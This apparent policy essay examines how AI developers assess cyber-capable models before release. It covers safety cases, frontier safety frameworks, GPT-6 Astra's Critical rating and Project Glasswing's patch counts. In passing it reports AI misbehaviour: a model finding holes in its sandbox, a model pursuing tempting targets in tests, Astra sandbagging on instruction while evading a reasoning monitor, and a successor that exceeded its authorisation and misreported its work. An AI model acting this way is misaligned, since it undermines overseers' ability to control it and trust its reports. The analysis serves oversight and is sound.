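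By August, OpenAI was warning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. Its November account describes three stages: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now aims to train its frontier models without a live internet connection, and it has its strongest models look for ways out of the system. It still learns from use, but it has put more checks between a new model and the public than its 2025 statement described.

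Robinson's criticism came before that account. A spokesperson replied to his essay by saying that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. The incidents of July make it hard to accept that OpenAI had done this, though the statement may fairly describe the company's aim.

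### Small steps and slow plants

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubts that OpenAI can always do this, because some new systems may differ greatly from anything it has released.

AISI's estimates give a rough idea of how often companies would need to release models for experience with one to give useful warning about the next. Up to February 2026, the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 16% between monthly releases and multiply by 2.4 between releases six months apart. Progress is less regular than this, as the jump in exploit-writing from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview showed. Experience with the older model would have given little warning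 of what the public could do with the newer one.

A safeguard that works on one model can also fail on the next. thezvi expects this to be most likely when a new ability makes the failure more dangerous, since that ability may also defeat the safeguard. The long-running model was a small-scale example, because the persistence that made it useful also let it find holes in its sandbox.

OpenAI's claim about society has a similar weakness. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that a series of predictable steps can still happen quickly. It notes that OpenAI promises continuous progress but also expects the world to change more than it has since the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The piece gives its author's views, not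 those of the whole institute.

Releasing models in small steps helps people adapt only if they respond to each step before the next one. If releases are monthly, a bank that installs patches within a week can respond to each one. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year will see 12 releases before it can install anything, so it has to adapt all at once to models that can handle tasks nearly six times as long.

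However, delaying a release doesn't make a plant's owners act, and some may ignore a danger until they face it. Defenders of release are partly right about this, but a developer can publish evidence of what a model does without releasing it. Anthropic's announcement in April prompted banks and software makers to work on patches while the public had no access to Mythos Preview.

### Tools for defenders

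Defenders outside the developer can't use a model until they have access to it. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. It also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

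The company's own figures show that a strong model can do a great deal for defenders, but OpenAI's staff found these flaws themselves and passed on the repairs. The owner of a Linux server benefits from a patch without using the model. This is close to the option, described in OpenAI's 2025 statement, of releasing what an AI has made but not the AI itself.

Other work requires defenders to have the model themselves. A power company may run its own software, or an unusual combination of products, that no developer will examine for it. Restricted release can meet this need for large companies, as Project Glasswing does, but a small town's waterworks is unlikely to be selected and would have to rely on a supplier or wait for wider access. This seems the best reason to extend access beyond a few selected defenders, although a town without security staff might get little from the model anyway.

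OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include targeted oversight for critical infrastructure. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in one test the model stayed within its authorised limits 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for the previous version. Lapses therefore fell from about one in 18 runs to one in 1,400. A defender who used the model for thousands of tasks should still expect a few lapses, and would want to know what they were before using it in a running plant.

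### When a trial is worth its risks

A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on containing the harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, which does 100 units of harm if it reaches the public. Tests before release find the fault half the time, which leaves a 15% chance that it is still there. A limited trial then finds 80% of the remaining faults, and the developer corrects any it finds. If the fault is present, the trial itself does 10 units of harm.

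| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Releases immediately | 30% of 100 | 30 |
| Tests, then releases | 15% of 100 | 15 |
| Tests, runs a contained trial, then releases | 15% of 10, plus 3% of 100 | 4.5 |
| Tests, runs a trial that contains nothing, then releases | 15% of 100, plus 3% of 100 | 18 |

The 3% is the chance that the fault is present and gets past both the tests and the trial. A contained trial cuts the expected harm by more than two thirds. But if the fault does its full 100 units of harm during the trial, the trial increases the expected harm, because people suffer the harm then and may suffer it again after the release.

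With these figures, the trial reduces harm as long as the fault does less than 80 units of damage during it, because the trial can be expected to prevent 80% of the 100 units. This limit doesn't depend on how likely the fault is, but the likelihood does affect how much delay and expense the trial is worth. If the chance of a fault is 15%, the trial reduces harm by 10.5 units on average. If better tests had already lowered that chance to 1%, the trial would reduce harm by only 0.7 units, and a long one might not be worth the delay.

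Public release can be justified in the same way if it protects the users of later models. Suppose a fault does 2 units of harm in today's weak model and would do 100 in its successor. If releasing today's model has an 80% chance of revealing the fault, the developer accepts 2 units of harm to prevent 80 on average. This was roughly OpenAI's position with GPT-3. If instead today's model could already do 100 units of harm and its successor 120, release would be just as informative but no longer justified, because it would do 100 units of harm to prevent 96 on average.

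When the possible harm is that large, a developer has to rely on other kinds of evidence. MIRI accuses OpenAI of treating experience with new models as the only valid evidence, and compares this to how tobacco and oil companies used scientific doubt to delay action. People can also reason from what they already know, and they have no duty to run an experiment that they expect to kill them. The accusation is a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote that it would not rely on "just" theory, and expert predictions of how GPT-3 would be misused were far off. Trager objects more mildly that it is strange to rely less on any tool that might help.

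MIRI is writing about human extinction, whereas a society can recover from most blackouts. Still, theory is more reliable for infrastructure than it was for GPT-3. Nobody could calculate in 2020 what spammers would want from a language model, but engineers know without a release what happens to a compressor when liquid floods it. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports Robinson's related warning that after an especially severe failure there may be no chance to improve and try again.

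Learning by release is a reasonable policy when a fault does little harm, somebody notices it, people can undo the damage and the developer can correct the model quickly. Spam from GPT-3 met these conditions. An AI assistant that gives bad maintenance advice at one utility may meet them too, if an engineer has to approve every action. A model that writes exploits for industrial controllers does not, since an attacker can keep an exploit secret for months and use it after the developer has closed the attacker's account. Correcting the model also doesn't protect a controller whose owner hasn't patched it yet.

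## What should a developer have to show before release?

Requiring developers to deal with harms before release means little unless someone can check whether they have done so. To meet the requirement, a developer must measure what the model can do, estimate the marginal risk, identify the people the model could hurt, test the safeguards, have outsiders check the results, and state in advance what would lead the developer to withdraw the model.

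### The six parts

Capability means what the model can do for a determined attacker, so testers should switch the safeguards off. Otherwise they can't tell what the model is unable to do from what it refuses to do. They should also give it good tools and as much computing power as a serious attacker would buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the tests of its flagship model, describes such results as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to make the model do more.

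To estimate marginal risk, the developer can give the same task to three groups of testers: one without AI, one with the best model already on sale and one with the new model. If, for example, the groups took control of a replica pumping station in 5%, 15% and 40% of attempts respectively, the new model would raise the success rate by 25 percentage points over the best model already on sale.

A rule that limits only marginal risk has a loophole, though. If each developer may raise the success rate 10 percentage points above what its rivals' released models allow, four releases can take it from 15% to 55% without anyone breaking the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found clauses that compare a developer's risk with its rivals' in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its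 safeguards if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would close the loophole.

The developer also has to look beyond the model and name the people at risk. "Critical infrastructure" is too vague for anyone to measure the threat. If the developer names, for example, towns with internet-connected controllers and one operator on duty, somebody can count those towns, ask how long they could run their pumps by hand, and find out whom to warn.

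Tests of safeguards have to account for attackers who keep trying. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If a separate filter then caught 95% of what got through, the chance per attempt would fall to about 0.4%, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose these to be difficult, but the calculation shows why a developer should also measure how soon it notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

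Outside checkers need enough access to reach a different conclusion from the developer's, and the freedom to publish it.

A condition for withdrawal should name an event, an action and a deadline. For example, a developer might promise to switch off a model's cyber functions within 24 hours if anyone publishes a trick that defeats most of its refusals. Without such a promise, the developer will have to decide what to do during a crisis, while paying customers depend on the model. These conditions don't work for open-weight models, so their developers should assess the risk as if the safeguards did not exist.

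### A safety case for a water utility

A safety case joins these parts into one argument. It begins with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI developers typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm itself.

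Consider an imaginary model that could help attack a water utility and that its developer wants to offer to the public through an app. The main claim might be that the release will add no more than one interrupted water supply every ten years. An outline of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't take over a waterworks | Trials on replica equipment, without safeguards and with expert help | One successful trial |
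| Safeguards stop most people who try to use it this way | Months of attempts by outside testers | A trick that works repeatedly |
| The model won't attack a utility unprompted | Long tasks on realistic networks that contain tempting targets | One attempt, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| The developer can stop misuse in time | Drills in which testers pose as customers | An attack that finishes before anyone notices |
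| Utilities can withstand the attacks that remain | A survey of exposed controllers and manual backups | Many utilities with neither protection nor a backup |

If the first claim holds, the developer can rely less on the others. It probably no longer holds for the strongest models, since a version of Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, but a developer could hardly argue from this result that its model is incapable. The developer's case then depends mainly on safeguards and on the utilities.

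Some invented figures show how the claims combine. Suppose 200 people a year try to use the model against a water utility, 10% of them get past the safeguards, and 5% of those interrupt a supply. That makes one interruption a year. If half of such interruptions would have happened without the model, the release adds one every two years, five times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to cut the share of people who get past the safeguards from 10% to 2%.

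A real developer would know some of these numbers only roughly, but stating them lets critics dispute each one specifically. For example, a water engineer who thinks attackers would interrupt a supply 20% of the time, not 5%, can show how that changes the result.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is much earlier than release. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

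Another weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to sell the model writes it. The case can be persuasive and still leave out evidence that would refute it. Better measurement won't fix this, so someone who didn't write the case has to look for that evidence.

### The companies' own thresholds

Developers now use a simpler arrangement. They define a dangerous level of capability in advance and promise certain safeguards if a model reaches it.

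A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them, without human help, in many real critical systems that are hardened (given extra protection by their makers). The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management decides.

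*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, said in 2025 that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The critique also said that the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI had a model above that threshold about 17 months after publishing it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework mostly set a single threshold for each danger and linked it to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It listed safeguards that the company "may include" once a model crossed the threshold. It was more precise about protecting the model's weights from theft, recommending higher levels of security for more capable models.

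Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was general too. For models at its third safety level, attackers with realistic resources had to be "highly unlikely" to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy did not yet define the safeguards for the level above. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, and two months later wrote that its policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the model back anyway, but its rules would not have stopped a less cautious management from releasing it.

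A framework's threshold for severe harm can also be too high to cover many attacks on infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI calls harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's policy has a lower threshold, more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. The £92 million that the WannaCry attack cost Britain's health service is below both dollar amounts. An attack that left a town of 20,000 people without water for a week would also fall below both companies' thresholds, unless many of them died. A company could keep every promise in such a framework and still release a model that made these smaller attacks common.

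### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues studied how much these policies commit companies to by grading the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

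Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing anything new.

Several of the gaps concern what the critics ask for. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, which is the first line of the safety case above. None set a meaningful numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Ten of the 12 paid little or no attention to changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled. All 12 scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference.

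The scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and a company may take more or less care than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The study also checks whether a promise exists but not whether it is good, so a company can score well with a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the study discloses this. Other rankings differ, too. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, put Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave Meta one point more.

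These limitations make the ranking doubtful but hardly affect the finding about missing numbers, which anyone can confirm by reading the frameworks. The study's explanation is generous to the companies, which it says have had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. But much of aviation's knowledge came from crashes, and assessment before release is meant to identify the risk of a blackout before one happens.

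### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what the most demanding of these thresholds meant in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

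OpenAI had stronger evidence for the rating than a public test score. Astra scored 100% on a public set of exploit-writing tasks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two zero-days that it had not been given.

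OpenAI also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. Human experts supervised but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

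The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported slightly less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition depends partly on what counts as hardened. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although this meant more work and a later release.

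OpenAI then argued that the safeguards were sufficient. It had trained Astra to refuse more often, and it blocked a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. It first gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop it.

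These safeguards have drawbacks. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the safeguards may also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with difficult tasks and tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but zero failures in, say, 300 tests would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to stress that observing no failures does not show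 that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI did much of what the six parts require. It tested capability thoroughly, tested the safeguards and brought in outsiders, but it was much less specific about who could be hurt. The system card lists the disruption of industrial control systems as one of three catastrophic scenarios, along with a self-spreading attack on common software and a major intrusion into the financial system. But it reports cyber results for browsers, operating systems, phones and databases, and none for industrial controllers. OpenAI has kept its fuller report on the safeguards internal, partly because the details could help attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but readers can't check how the company got from the evidence to the word "sufficient".

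Evidence that a model can hide its abilities weakens this whole method. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It found no sign that Astra does this without being told to. Hiding skill can only lower a model's score, so the danger is small for now in cybersecurity, where Astra already has the highest rating. The danger is greater where a low score leads to weaker safeguards, as it could in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High.

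### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version. Besides the model's trouble staying within its authorisation, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited shortcomings in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News. Jain also said the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task got difficult.

Both failures matter to plant operators. A maintenance assistant that changes a setting without permission is dangerous, and it is more dangerous if its report omits the change, because the operator won't know what to reverse.

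OpenAI released a model that it considered capable of attacking hardened systems and withheld that model's successor because of how the successor behaved. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI trusts its safeguards against misuse more than it trusts a model that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI did not publish the standard the successor had to meet or how it scored, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly missed or fell far short.

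Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no manufacturer would sell. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and warned that testing one AI agent at a time may not predict what a group will do. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight, because such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. He pointed out that training a model until it passes the test it failed may not fix the cause of the failure, so the developer needs evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations.

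OpenAI says it has since made safety cases part of its routine. According to a company statement from November, as summarised by the Chinese news site ITHome, the process slows releases but gives OpenAI more confidence in them. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a withdrawal condition with a deadline, but it applies to research inside the company, not to a model the public is using.

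### Who checks the developer?

In all these cases the developer chose the tests, set the threshold and decided whether it had met it, and it can also change the threshold. By 18 August, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework it used to rate Astra two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite may well improve the rules, but a company that sets its own threshold and judges its own results will find it hard to convince anyone else.

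Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview raised the same problem. To support its count of thousands of serious flaws, the company offered the 198 reports that its hired experts had reviewed. These reports don't show how many false alarms the model produced, or how many of the flaws a cheaper existing tool would have found. The digital fingerprints that Anthropic published in place of the details can show that it was honest about when it found a flaw, but not that the flaw mattered.

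The UK's AI Security Institute gave some independent support to both companies. Its tests of Mythos Preview confirmed a real advance in cyber skill. Astra's system card includes the institute's findings on how easily people could monitor the model. The institute found that Astra can solve much harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing down its reasoning, and has much more control over what its written reasoning contains. It concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so. The institute had little time and could not complete the tests most relevant to an attack on infrastructure, in which the model uses tools to carry out tasks. Independent testing is less useful when the developer's release date limits how much the tester can do.

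The four organisations that OpenAI brought in during November have more time and better access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, and a safety case needs this kind of search. ITPro does not report that any of the four can block a release.

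OpenAI went further on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), proposing that developers across the industry should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build models beyond agreed levels of capability. It suggested measuring capability with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and other tests. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the company's chief scientist concedes the figures are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the danger a model poses to a waterworks, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how well they write exploits. It could not replace a full assessment, but it might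 help to decide when a developer must start one.

### What a developer can't repair

Even an honest and thorough assessment won't prevent some harms, because their causes lie outside the company. No AI developer can replace a 15-year-old controller that can't store a password, hire a night shift for a small utility or make a factory disconnect its equipment from the internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and a lack of money for maintenance and recovery.

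Some researchers conclude that policy focuses too much on models. They argue that harm comes from interactions between a technology, an organisation and its surroundings, so a safe model does not guarantee a safe water supply. Developers also lack the knowledge that engineers and local officials have about protecting a waterworks. And protecting a controller defends it against every attacker, including one who uses another company's model or no AI at all. The attacks on Siemens controllers support the last point, since the agencies' main advice, to disconnect the equipment, works whether or not the attacker uses AI.

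The argument on the other side is that restricting a model is faster than securing the equipment. A developer can restrict a model in a day with one decision, while thousands of owners have to act before the equipment is safe, and many have neither staff nor money. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 utilities have exposed controllers, and that each has a 10% chance a year of a successful attack if the model is public and 6% if it isn't. Withholding the model prevents four attacks a year on average. Disconnecting a controller reduces the chance to 1% even with the model public. If all 100 owners do this, they prevent nine attacks a year, but if only 30 do, they prevent fewer than three. At least 45 owners would have to disconnect their controllers to prevent more attacks than withholding the model would.

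On these figures, the dispute is mostly about how many owners will act and how soon. People who favour protecting downstream systems are right that lasting repairs have to be made there, but their case is weakest in the months after a new model appears, when few owners have acted. OpenAI proposes that governments encourage investment in security and calls for putting advanced AI "into defenders' hands". Both measures could lead more owners to act, though OpenAI also sells the AI it recommends.

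A developer should not have to wait until every utility is secure, since some never will be, but it should assess its model against utilities as they are. A safety case that assumes updated software and controllers disconnected from the internet would understate the risk, because attackers would have little use for the model against utilities that well protected. If a survey finds 100 exposed waterworks, the developer has to include them in its estimate of harm, even though somebody else left them exposed.

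## Did Project Glasswing's head start get the flaws fixed?

Project Glasswing is the main real-world test of addressing risks before a public release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public so that the owners of important software could fix flaws in their code first. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain it. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Glasswing's partners also fixed flaws in their own products, but no public record shows how many.

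### Who got the model, and on what terms

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven outside partners. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud business), three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to stage mock attacks on their own systems.

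Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It gave $4 million, 4% of that maximum, to open-source security organisations that help volunteers cope with bug reports. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

None of the eleven was a utility, a hospital or a maker of industrial controllers. According to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), some suppliers of operational technology resented being left out. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water, health care and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

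| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Glasswing, with about 50 organisations |
| 22 May | It publishes the first results |
| 2 June | It adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| Late summer | Duke Energy and other US power companies get access |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a wider access programme |
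| 8 October | It launches a scanner for open-source projects and a programme for OT defenders |

### Nine weeks to Fable 5

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes it as Mythos with several layers of safeguards. If a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Opus 4.8 also answered requests that touched on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, but at first without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

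Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for this. The difficulty, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager acknowledged that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the older model.

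How long the head start lasted therefore depends on whether the safeguards worked. If they did, attackers still lacked Mythos's cyber skills on 9 June and Glasswing's members kept their lead. But on 12 June Amazon told the White House about a way round the safeguards, and the government's response led Anthropic to suspend the model.

Nine weeks is short for software repair. Anthropic's disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. For one reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out. The water and power organisations that joined on 2 June had a week before the release. The security chief of Duke Energy, one of the largest American power companies, said it got access only in late summer, after the industry had spent months asking Anthropic and the government for it (Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la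 IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026)).

### What Anthropic's own figures show

Fixing a flaw takes several steps. Claude searches a program and reports possible flaws, which Anthropic calls candidates. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, rates how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainer. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for every candidate. The maintainer writes a patch, and users then have to install it.

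Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage. These counts cover only open-source software and include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them without the outside check) | 5,087 |
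| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have thus patched 12.4% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6.1% in the spring. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reports on 22 May, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number fixed at 97. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch has nearly tripled since then, from 1,499 to 4,458.

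### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, has followed Glasswing since April and is much more critical. His 9 November analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger has 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic has marked 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed.

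The 217 fixes are 0.57% of all candidates and 4.1% of the 5,276. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the first share as less than 0.5%, which is slightly too low. The 4.1% is a fairer measure, because nobody has checked most of the candidates and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. But Poireault overstates how much checking was done by calling all 5,276 validated. Many went to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic warns that such reports may include false alarms.

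Anthropic has two figures for fixes, 629 on its summary page and 217 in its ledger, and they show different trends. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 fixes on the summary page and 202 in the ledger. Since then the ledger has gained 15 fixes, which VulnCheck presents as evidence of failure, but the summary page has gained 208. The gap may exist because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends, so an entry may not yet show that a patch exists. Until Anthropic explains the difference, outsiders can't tell whether repairs have nearly stopped or are continuing slowly.

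### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

The ledger omits most of what Glasswing's partners did with their own code. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than VulnCheck counts for the entire ledger. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

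A company that finds a flaw in its own product already employs people who know the code and can issue an update, so it doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a stranger's report. The results of Claude Security, which companies use on their own code, show the same advantage. In three weeks, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public.

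The partners' total has apparently grown a great deal since May. Infobae, citing a security firm that cited Anthropic, reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but not how many the partners fixed. If they fixed just 1%, that would be 1,290, about twice the number of open-source fixes on Anthropic's summary page. So nobody can tell from the ledger whether Glasswing succeeded or failed without also knowing how many flaws the partners fixed.

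A patch also has to reach the machines that need it. Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't show how many people have installed them. The old code may run for months in a plant that rarely shuts down.

### Why so few open-source flaws have patches

Claude can propose a flaw much faster than a person can confirm it. On 8 October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and checked about 6,000 by hand. Less than four weeks later it had almost 9,000 more candidates, but outside firms had checked only about 400 more. At that rate, people would need more than five years to check the remaining 31,590, even if Claude found nothing new.

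Confirmed flaws can also wait to be reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

The maintainers also have too little time. Several told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Besides Anthropic's reports, they were dealing with a flood of poor ones that other people had generated with AI. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably counts only those already patched.

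Duplicates waste some of this time. The ledger showed 2 in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase therefore shows that Claude found many bugs more than once and that Anthropic reported many of them before noticing the repetition. VulnCheck instead takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Better evidence for this concern is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them.

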